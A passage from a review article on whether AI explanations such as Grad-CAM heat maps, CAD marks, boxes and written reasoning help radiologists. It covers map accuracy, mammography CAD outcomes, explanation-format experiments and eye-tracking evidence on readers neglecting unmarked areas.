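All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate was 66% lower. Maps were least accurate for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings, as expected from the coarse grid.

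A model that classified X-rays well could still produce poor maps. The model was excellent at detecting support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet the hottest point of its map fell on the device in only 36% of cases, and the average overlap was 16%. A clinician who judged the model by these maps would have greatly underestimated it.

Grad-CAM did have better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly better for any finding. The radiologists did not agree perfectly either, and their best average overlap for any finding was 72%, for an enlarged heart. Maps also tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident, but the correlation across all findings was weak, at 0.29.

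The test cannot distinguish between two possible causes of a poor score. The model may have relied on something irrelevant, in which case the map correctly shows a flaw in the model. Or the model may have used the right tissue but the method drew the map badly, which could lead a doctor to reject a sound answer. Either way, the map is an unreliable basis for judging one patient's result. The Decoder quotes Rajpurkar as concluding that heat maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". According to Harvard Catalyst, clinics that use such software on chest X-rays already rely on the maps for quality assurance.

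### Whether newer maps do better

Some later results look much better. The Grad-CAM maps of lung cancer by Nady and colleagues reached an average overlap of 72%, though on images from only 24 patients. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 95 matched the expected area at least partly. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. But all 100 maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review could not show how plausible the maps look when the model is wrong. A partial match is also a much easier standard to meet than overlap, since a broad patch across half a lung could qualify. The researchers describe the maps as coarse localisation.

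A stricter test gave a less favourable result. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a model to detect distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, on magnetic resonance images. It combined one network that captures the whole image with another for fine detail, and an "attention gate" gave more weight to the regions that seemed most relevant. The model was correct on about 95% of images. The researchers compared its highlight maps with those of nine alternatives, including each network alone and versions using SHAP, another common explanation method.

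The new maps placed an average of 30% of their heat inside a radiologist's outline of the diseased muscle, compared with 9% for maps from the whole-image network. On a public set of breast ultrasound images, where the task was to classify lesions, the figures were 11% and 7%. The new design improved the maps, but most of the heat still fell outside the disease. The muscle results come from only five outlined images and ranged from 6% to 80%, so the 30% average is very uncertain.

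Measuring how well a map overlaps an outline tests whether the map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. To test that, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each image starting with the hottest parts and recorded how the model's probability changed, then repeated the test starting with the coolest parts. If the map is faithful, blurring the hottest parts should lower the probability far more. On the muscle images, the difference between the two tests averaged 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is almost zero. The model may have used many regions at once, so that blurring any one of them had little effect, but then a map with one hot patch misrepresents how the model worked.

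Seven radiologists then judged five of the new maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. A few found individual maps fairly useful, but the comments also included "too generic" and "incomplete". Five of the radiologists said that they distrusted the model and the other two leaned that way, although it was right about 95% of the time. Critics usually worry about the opposite problem, that heat maps will make people trust bad software.

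### What radiologists see in a highlighted area

The critics' second premise is that readers supply their own reasons, which implies that different readers may supply different ones. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested this with 36 radiologists at a conference. The radiologists saw lung images from 20 patients, half of whom had cancer, with heat maps from a cancer-detection model, and described the highlighted areas in the words they would use in a report.

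The researchers made these maps with occlusion instead of Grad-CAM. The software covers a small block of the scan, records how much the model's cancer score changes, and repeats this across the whole scan. Blocks that change the score most appear hottest. This is easier to understand than Grad-CAM, but it is slow because the model has to analyse the scan again for every block.

The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas and agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 (12%). That figure seems to rest on a strict standard of agreement. On average, 50% to 72% of radiologists agreed on a label, depending on whether the patient had cancer and whether the model was right. The study also had no arm without heat maps, and radiologists might have disagreed as much about the plain images. Still, the labels with nearly perfect agreement were mainly for normal structures such as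 blood vessels. Two radiologists persuaded by the same map to accept the same answer may have different reasons for accepting it.

The study also offers some evidence on how often wrong answers come with plausible maps. The model had wrongly called three of the benign cases malignant. In each, most radiologists described the highlighted area as a nodule, and they used terms such as "adenocarcinoma" and "lobulated" significantly more often than for the benign cases the model got right. Gandomkar and colleagues infer that showing the location alone would not let radiologists rule out some of these false alarms. Critics would expect this pattern, since a model is most likely to raise a false alarm over tissue that also looks suspicious to people. But three cases cannot establish a rate, and the radiologists were describing areas, not deciding whether to accept the model's advice. Jabbour and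 colleagues tested that decision in 457 clinicians in an experiment published in 2023.

### What happened with older mammography CAD

The other evidence against highlights comes from CAD marks, which were not meant to explain anything. The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammography in 1998, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay extra for its use. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Early research had shown that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but it was much less clear whether the marks would help radiologists find more cancers in daily practice.

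*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three American states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted computer-aided detection during that time, so the researchers could compare results before and after adoption, and between facilities with and without it.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered a later period, from 2003 to 2009, when digital images were replacing film. It compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by a total of 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

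| | Fenton and colleagues: before CAD | Fenton and colleagues: after CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | Lehman and colleagues: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the earlier study, the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), but the fall in specificity was statistically significant and meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%.

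Radiologists were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue when they used CAD. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. A greater readiness to recall women would not alone explain this difference, because it would have raised sensitivity and lowered specificity along the same ROC curve. However, the facilities that chose to buy the software may have differed in other ways.

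Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammography in a period when CAD was already common. Their study largely answers three objections that defenders of CAD could raise to the earlier findings: that only seven facilities had adopted it, that their radiologists were still learning to use it, and that the images were on film. Lehman and colleagues did not find the extra false alarms, but they also found no sign of a benefit.

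One of its analyses even suggests harm. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with CAD. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but CAD was not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed. The upper end of the interval is also close to 1, the value for no effect.

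These studies are more informative about marks than most newer ones, because the output of older CAD was essentially just the marks. It did not decide how many radiologists would read an examination or which women to recall. The results therefore reflect the marks and the quality of the software that placed them. The studies cannot show why the marks failed to help. Radiologists may have dismissed correct marks among the many false ones, or searched the rest of the breast less carefully, a possibility that Drew and colleagues investigated with eye tracking in 2012.

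### What current AI changes

Older CAD systems relied largely on features that engineers chose by hand, such as the brightness of a spot or the shape of its edge. Deep-learning systems learn their features from large collections of images, make fewer false marks, and usually attach a score to each finding, so a radiologist can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Hospitals can also choose to show marks only on the most suspicious examinations, as the MASAI trial did. Because MASAI assigned participants at random, its results are harder to dismiss than comparisons between facilities. A null result for the old software is therefore weak evidence that marks from a better system would also fail.

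Older CAD could mark cancers that radiologists had missed, yet it brought no clear gain in routine use. That history is a reason for caution about what to accept as proof that current highlights help. Much of the evidence for them comes from reader studies, which use selected cases and readers who know they are being tested. The US radiologists whom Louis and colleagues studied still had the older CAD marks on screen in 2022.

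Cancer is also as rare in screening as it was when older CAD was in use, so most marks are still false alarms. Even at the strictest Transpara setting in the FDA's file, about six out of seven flagged women would not have cancer. But radiologists have far less to check than with older CAD, which often left at least one mark on a healthy examination.

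## The case that the form of the explanation decides

Supporters and critics of highlighting draw on evidence from very different displays. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist placed the arrows that helped physicians. Critics object to the coarse patches that Grad-CAM produces, and older CAD systems marked faint and strong suspicions in much the same way. Some researchers therefore hold that whether highlights help depends on how they are drawn, because clinicians make different decisions when software displays the same AI output differently.

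Software that detects a possible nodule in the left lung can show it to a radiologist in several ways. It can outline the nodule, leaving the tissue inside visible, and print a confidence of 60% beside it. A coloured patch over the area is easier to notice than an outline but hides some of what she needs to see. The software can also show an X-ray of another patient with a similar nodule, but then she has to compare two images. If it describes the finding in a sentence, she has to find the place herself.

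The weaker claim is that form changes how much an explanation helps, which researchers can test by showing clinicians the same AI output in two forms. The stronger claim is that form decides whether an explanation helps or harms. Testing this also requires a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation, because the better of the two forms could still be worse than no explanation.

Few experiments are designed for either test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 68 studies that used a single explanation format and 14 that combined text with visuals. Even a single format involves many choices. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2024) used X-rays of spinal fractures to study a heat map's colour scheme and the level of detail it highlights as separate design questions.

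### Boxes against example images

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions gave 220 physicians in the United States eight chest X-ray cases that Gaube and colleagues had used before. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of the 220 were residents. Each physician first looked at the X-ray without advice. They then saw advice from a supposed AI tool called ChestAId, with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%, and could accept, edit or reject it.

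Some physicians were randomly assigned to see boxes around the areas of the X-ray that the diagnosis was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists created both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system. Every physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

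| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant when the advice was correct (7.5 points) but not when it was wrong (2.5 points, p = 0.39). Physicians received wrong advice on only a quarter of the cases, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

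Much of the advantage of boxes came from two cases. On a rib fracture, 64% of physicians were right with boxes and 46% with example images. On a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. On one of the collapsed lungs, 97% were right with either format. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, and an X-ray of someone else's broken rib does not show where this patient's break is. The result fits the argument that showing the location helps most when the finding is hard to spot.

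The researchers also proposed a less flattering explanation, which they call "simple trust". They scored it by how closely each physician's final diagnosis matched the advice and how quickly they reached that diagnosis. A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores roughly twice as high as one who does so after 20, and one who quickly goes against it gets a negative score. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong.

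The researchers describe simple trust as reliance without verification, but their measure cannot show whether a physician verified the advice. A box shows her where to look, so she might check the diagnosis properly and still finish sooner. The result for wrong advice is more worrying, because boxes made physicians agree with it faster when careful checking should have led them to reject it. But physicians were wrong roughly three quarters of the time with both formats, so it is unclear whether the faster agreement caused any extra errors.

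The benefit of boxes also depended on the physician's expertise and the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, and radiologists did so only if it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found boxes shown with high confidence especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. This complicated pattern comes from one experiment and only just reached statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.04). The boxes were also tighter when confidence was high, so the pattern could be due to either the stated confidence or the better-placed boxes.

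The design's biggest gap is that nobody saw the advice without an explanation. If physicians given only the diagnosis would have been right 85% of the time, the boxes added about 8 points and the example images added nothing, but if they would have been right 93% of the time, the boxes added nothing and the example images lowered accuracy. Gaube and colleagues found gains with arrows, which makes it more likely that the boxes helped, but those gains were smaller than 7.5 points.

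*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, using AI output with or without an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with the explanation and 79.1% without it, an estimated effect of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

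Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the disease. If 90.4% is their sensitivity, the whole gain came from specificity, which would have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. Supporters would expect this if explanations help radiologists dismiss the software's false alarms, although some of the false alarms may have been the radiologists' own.

The Johns Hopkins results also show that accuracy depended much more on whether the advice was correct than on the form of the explanation. When the advice was correct, replacing boxes with example images changed accuracy by 7.5 points on average. Compared with correct advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 69 points with boxes and 59 points with example images.

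### Outlines, heat maps or both

The cleanest test of the modest claim varies only how the AI's results are displayed. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) ran Lunit's chest software on X-rays from 249 patients who came to a South Korean emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. Five trainee radiologists read every X-ray three times, at least a month apart. One display outlined each suspicious area and gave the confidence as a number. Another used a heat map, with red for high confidence and blue for low, and the third combined the two.

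Hong and colleagues randomised the order of the displays for each reader and each X-ray, so practice and memory could not consistently favour one display. That bias was possible in the lung cancer study by Nady and colleagues.

| | Outline | Heat map | Both | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Share of individual abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |
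| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |

Sensitivity was significantly higher with the combined display than with the outline (p = 0.007). Specificity was about 89% with all three displays, so the gain did not come with more false alarms. Of the 162 X-rays with an important abnormality, each trainee caught about five more with the combined display than with the outline. The heat map alone did not differ significantly in sensitivity from either of the other displays, though trainees found more individual abnormalities with it than with the outline. Hong and colleagues think the colour may have drawn the trainees' attention.

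Five extra cases is a small gain compared with the number the software found and the trainees still missed. The software alone identified the abnormality on about 137 of the 162 X-rays, while the trainees identified about 116 with the best display, so they must have dismissed many correct marks. Changing from the outline to the combined display closed only about a fifth of the gap between the trainees and the software. Accepting every mark would not have solved the problem, because the software's specificity was only 70%.

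The participants were five trainees from one hospital, so the results may not apply to experienced radiologists. Because the trainees never read the X-rays without the software, the study can rank the three displays but cannot show whether any of them is better than no display.

After the reading, the five trainees rated the displays. Three liked the combined display best, and the group rated it highest for visibility and ease of interpretation, but also the most visually tiring. Hong and colleagues suggest that colours, lines and numbers on the same image could fatigue radiologists who read many X-rays in one sitting. The fatigue rating was the trainees' impression, not a measured decline in performance.

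### Marks that show the strength of a suspicion

A yes-or-no mark leaves out information that the software has. With a threshold of 40 out of 100, findings that score 41 and 95 get the same mark, and one that scores 39 gets none. A graded mark shows those differences, for instance by using a stronger colour for a higher score.

In three experiments published in 2016, psychologists tested whether people can use this extra information. Volunteers chose which of six clusters of coloured dots was most likely to be the target, which tended to be redder than the others. A simulated CAD system had separate evidence about each cluster, so volunteers could do better by combining that evidence with the colours than by using either alone. In the yes-or-no version, the system put a ring around 90% of targets and 10% of the other clusters. In the graded version, it put a ring around every cluster, with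 a stronger colour for higher suspicion.

In all three experiments, volunteers separated targets from non-targets better with graded marks than with yes-or-no marks, as measured by AUC. The advantage was modest, and it was weakest in the second experiment, which included sessions where targets were rare. Making the yes-or-no marks stricter or more lenient had no detectable effect.

The third experiment added a compromise that gave graded marks only to clusters above the threshold. Volunteers did better with it than with yes-or-no marks, and not detectably worse than when every cluster was graded. This version is the most relevant to current products, since Transpara also scores each finding it marks. But each experiment had only 12 to 15 volunteers, and none of them was reading a medical image.

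Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, used a task slightly closer to mammography. They asked 50 undergraduates to find a letter T among Ls in stacks of 13 layers, which imitated digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a series of slices. One group had no help. The others saw one of four aids:

- circles around likely targets
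- circles with a probability beside each
- circles with probabilities that appeared only on request
- a rating for the whole display, modelled on the standard BI-RADS scale for breast images, with no location

The students who automatically saw circles, with or without probabilities, had on average a 39% higher hit rate (the share of targets found) than the other three groups. They were also about 17 seconds faster. The students who saw only the overall rating did no better than those with no help.

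Comparing the rating with the circles comes close to isolating the highlight effect for detection marks, and the location seems to have provided all of the benefit. However, the task makes locations especially useful, because anyone who looks straight at a T will recognise it, while a reader can look straight at a cancer and not recognise it. Each group also had only about ten students.

The circles shown on request could have given students the same information as the automatic circles with probabilities, but they produced no benefit. The timing of a mark can therefore matter as well as its appearance.

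### A heat map before the answer

An experiment with radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, comes closest to supporting the bolder claim. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students for *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Each participant reviewed three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They judged each image first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM heat map. After seeing all the images from an examination, they received the AI's verdict, "pathology" or "no pathology", with a percentage confidence.

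Averaged over students and qualified staff, accuracy on examinations with an abnormality was 65.9% unaided, fell to 57.6% with the heat map and rose to 72.4% after the verdict. Both changes were statistically significant. Output from the same model appears to have helped or harmed accuracy depending on the form in which it was shown.

One likely reason is that participants saw the heat map before they knew the AI's answer. A bright patch over the wrist could accompany either "pathology" or "no pathology". Most other displays avoid this ambiguity by showing the answer and the highlight together.

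The rise in accuracy after participants saw the AI's verdict is less convincing than the earlier fall with the heat map. Participants gave their unaided and heat-map answers one image at a time, but their final answer covered the whole examination. A fracture may be visible in only one of two views, so a participant could correctly see nothing in the other view and still be marked wrong. Seeing all the views could therefore have raised accuracy even without the AI's verdict. This cannot explain the earlier fall, because both of those answers were for single images.

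The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues deliberately chose one that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a clinic. Its heat maps may often have highlighted the wrong place, and a better model's maps might not have lowered accuracy. Many participants also read the images on a phone, where fine detail is hard to see.

### Explanations in words

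Critics say heat maps leave out the reasons behind the AI's output. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can put such reasons in writing. Written reasons do not point to a place on the image as highlights do, but they offer another test of whether the form of an explanation matters.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (here a ranked list of five possibilities, each with a short justification), or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

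| Format | Cases the model got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Share who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% for the first choice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

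Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over working without AI. It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). The amount of text does not explain the result, because the list was the longest format (about 209 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step format).

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got one more of the 20 cases right than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still did better than the diagnosis-only group after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct (p = 0.016).

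Spitzer and colleagues also ran a stricter check, keeping only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They note that this check removes the cases on which the model's support made the most difference, but it is still the fairest comparison of form. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by giving radiologists a better answer.

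Spitzer and colleagues argue that written reasoning lets radiologists spot the model's mistakes. Their data support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. When its diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, radiologists in the step-by-step group agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). If they had checked the reasoning closely, they should have agreed at least a little less often when it was faulty. In 2024, Kayser and colleagues studied the same problem by varying whether written and visual explanations were correct.

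The list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Doctors use differential diagnosis to avoid settling on an answer too early, but a list from software may have the opposite effect.

Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and each radiologist saw a single format, so differences in skill between the groups may have affected the results. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, so on these cases the radiologists would have gained more by copying its answers than by evaluating its reasons.

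### What clinicians prefer

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about eight ways of explaining an AI diagnosis. They describe the participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students and only 12% specialised in radiology. A box combined with a written report came first on all four questions and scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. A box alone scored 3.67, a diagnosis with no explanation 3.24, and a heat map 2.73, so participants found the diagnosis easier to understand with no explanation than with a heat map.

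The survey cannot show that a box with a report makes diagnoses more accurate. Participants saw only one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis per format, so a single difficult X-ray could make a format look bad. Wagner and Schlippe also do not report how often participants would have been right without AI. Across all formats, about half of participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and even with the favourite format, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. These figures suggest that wrong AI advice is a risk, but they cannot be used to rank the formats. The speed scores are also participants' opinions of how fast a format would be.

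Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* valued heat maps much more, calling the heat map and the confidence level the most essential features of AI support for chest X-rays. One said that the map raised his confidence "because I can see what it saw". The two groups may have been judging different things, since the interviewed radiologists described maps that work as detection marks, while the survey's map explained a model's classification.

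The table below sets out what each format did for performance, so that it can be compared with what clinicians thought of it.

| Study | Format | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins experiment | Boxes | Example images | 7.5 points more accurate with correct advice, no clear difference with wrong advice |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | AI output with explanation | AI output alone | Balanced accuracy 4.7 points higher |
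| Hong and colleagues | Outline and heat map | Outline alone | Sensitivity 3.3 points higher, specificity about the same |
| Dot experiments | Graded marks | Yes-or-no marks | Modestly higher AUC |
| Sabo and Sarno | Circles shown automatically | Overall rating, circles on request or no help | Hit rate 39% higher |
| Rainey and colleagues | Heat map without an answer | No AI | About 8 points less accurate on abnormal examinations |
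| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | Diagnosis only | 7.2 points more accurate, no significant effect on matched cases |

Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation format improves their performance. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment did not rate the AI's advice as significantly more useful with boxes than with example images, even though boxes made them more accurate when the advice was correct. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues found the three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed by format. Preference and performance did coincide for the combined display that Hong and colleagues tested, but only in a group of five trainees, and the researchers note that the match was imperfect. A hospital that chooses a display based on its radiologists' preferences could easily overlook the one that would help them most.

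## Do marks draw attention away from unmarked areas?

A box or circle shows the reader where to look, which seems to explain much of its benefit. But a radiologist who looks longer at a marked spot must either spend more time on the whole image or less on the rest of it. Researchers have tested whether marks lead lay volunteers and radiologists to neglect unmarked areas, often using eye trackers, which record where a person is looking.

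### Two ways to miss an unmarked lesion

Marks draw a reader's gaze because a coloured box stands out from grey tissue and gives her an obvious place to start. She may also assume that an unmarked area, such as the whole left breast, contains nothing to find.

That assumption is partly reasonable. In the earlier screening example, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, only about 1.3 in 1,000 of the women without a mark have cancer, so a radiologist has good reason to be less suspicious of their mammograms. But it does harm if she misses a cancer she could have seen because she stops searching too soon or becomes too reluctant to call anything suspicious.

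An eye tracker can help tell these two failures apart. It records fixations, the brief pauses during which the eye takes in detail. If no fixation falls near a missed lesion, the reader probably never looked at it. If her gaze rested on the lesion and she still called the image normal, she dismissed it. The method is imperfect, since she may notice something in her peripheral vision or look straight at a lesion without registering it. But the distinction matters because searching more widely would not help a reader who dismisses what she sees.

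Readers are also poor judges of how thoroughly they have searched. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to show where they had looked. Their answers were no better than guesses. So a radiologist's assurance that she still checks the whole image is weak evidence that she does.

### Searching for letters

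Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, ran two eye-tracking experiments with 47 people with no medical training. In one, volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls, and simulated CAD software marked some of the likely targets. Volunteers without the software found 81% of the targets. Those with the software found 97% of the targets it marked, but only 56% of those it left unmarked.

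Incomplete searching seems to explain this loss. Volunteers with the software spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest less thoroughly, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*. In the other experiment, the targets were easy to see but hard to identify, and the loss on unmarked targets disappeared. If volunteers had dismissed anything without a mark, they should have missed unmarked targets in that experiment too.

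Drew told AuntMinnie that the benefit for marked targets and the cost for unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. Whether they do depends on how many targets the software marks. The volunteers gained 16 percentage points on marked targets and lost 25 on unmarked ones. If p is the share of targets with a mark, total sensitivity rises only when

16p > 25(1 − p), which means p > 25/41 ≈ 0.61

Marks therefore have to cover about 61% of targets before people find more targets overall than they would alone. The volunteers would find 76.5% of all targets if half were marked, which is worse than working alone, and 88.8% if 80% were marked.

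This break-even point ignores false alarms. If marks also lead readers to recall more healthy women, a small gain in sensitivity may not justify the extra recalls. The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same however good the software is. Readers might rely more on software that rarely misses anything, and then be less likely to find the targets it does miss. Still, the trade-off may help explain the disappointing results of older CAD.

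### When cancer is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment with images of overlapping objects, people missed 7% of the tools they were looking for when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. They seem to stop searching too early, although stopping early is usually the right choice when almost no images contain a target.

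Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested how marks affect searches when cancer is rare. They pasted a picture of a real tumour onto normal mammograms and taught 24 volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, to recognise it. Each volunteer then judged 5,000 images over five sessions, and 100 of the images (2%) contained the cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these images, marked a different part of the breast in 20, and was absent from the other 20. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box. The volunteers knew that the box would usually be right but could be wrong or missing.

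Volunteers who searched with the software missed 5.6% of cancers when the box was around the cancer, 14.8% when the box was elsewhere and 25.8% when there was no box. A separate group of 24 volunteers, who searched without software, missed 10.2%.

Omitting the box did more harm than misplacing it. Cancer was present in 80 of the 1,250 images with a box (6.4%) but in only 20 of the 3,750 without one (0.5%), so a box anywhere was a reason to keep looking, and the lack of one made cancer even less likely. Volunteers also decided quickly when no box appeared, taking an average of 0.67 seconds on cancer-free images, compared with 0.93 seconds in the group that had no software.

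The result depended on cancers being rare. The volunteers also judged a set in which half of the images contained the cancer, and they missed only 1.7% of cancers when the image had no box and 2.5% when the box was elsewhere. A test with many cancers may therefore understate how much marks draw attention away from unmarked areas.

The group with the software judged five times as many images with rare cancers as the unaided volunteers did, so some of the software group's extra misses could have come from boredom.

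Kunar and colleagues then made the task more realistic by using four different cancers and four benign masses, with new groups of volunteers. The table below shows the share of cancers that volunteers missed when cancers were rare. Its last row combines the three above it, weighted by how often each situation occurred.

| | One familiar cancer | Varied masses |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
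| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Software on, but no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers with the software on | 11.5% | 9.9% |

For the single cancer, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. Boxes covered 60% of the cancers and would have had to cover about 69% for the gains to equal the losses, by the same calculation as for the letters.

For the varied masses, the software seems to have halved the misses. But volunteers who used it were also much readier to report a mass. On images without one, they raised a false alarm 47% of the time when there was a box and 32% when there was none, compared with 13% for volunteers without the software. People who report masses more often will miss fewer of them even if they search no better.

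Another group used the software to judge images, half of which contained one of the varied masses. The software's benefit nearly disappeared, as these volunteers missed about 8.0% of the cancers, compared with 8.5% for people without it. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms overall.

With the varied masses, volunteers also found some cancers but dismissed them as harmless. After reporting a mass, they had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They correctly identified about 72% of the cancers they had found inside a box and 74% of those on images without a box, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else. Kunar and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have assumed the software would have marked anything dangerous. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, what people hear about the software beforehand also affects how much they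 over-rely on it.

Radiologists have far more training than these volunteers and might resist a misleading box. But Kunar and colleagues cite a small study from 2004 in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses that CAD had not marked. The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In one experiment, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's normal work over several months, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Other clinical studies found that prevalence had little or no effect.

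### How radiologists search with AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without AI. The software, Transpara 2.1.0 according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

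| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until gaze reached the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

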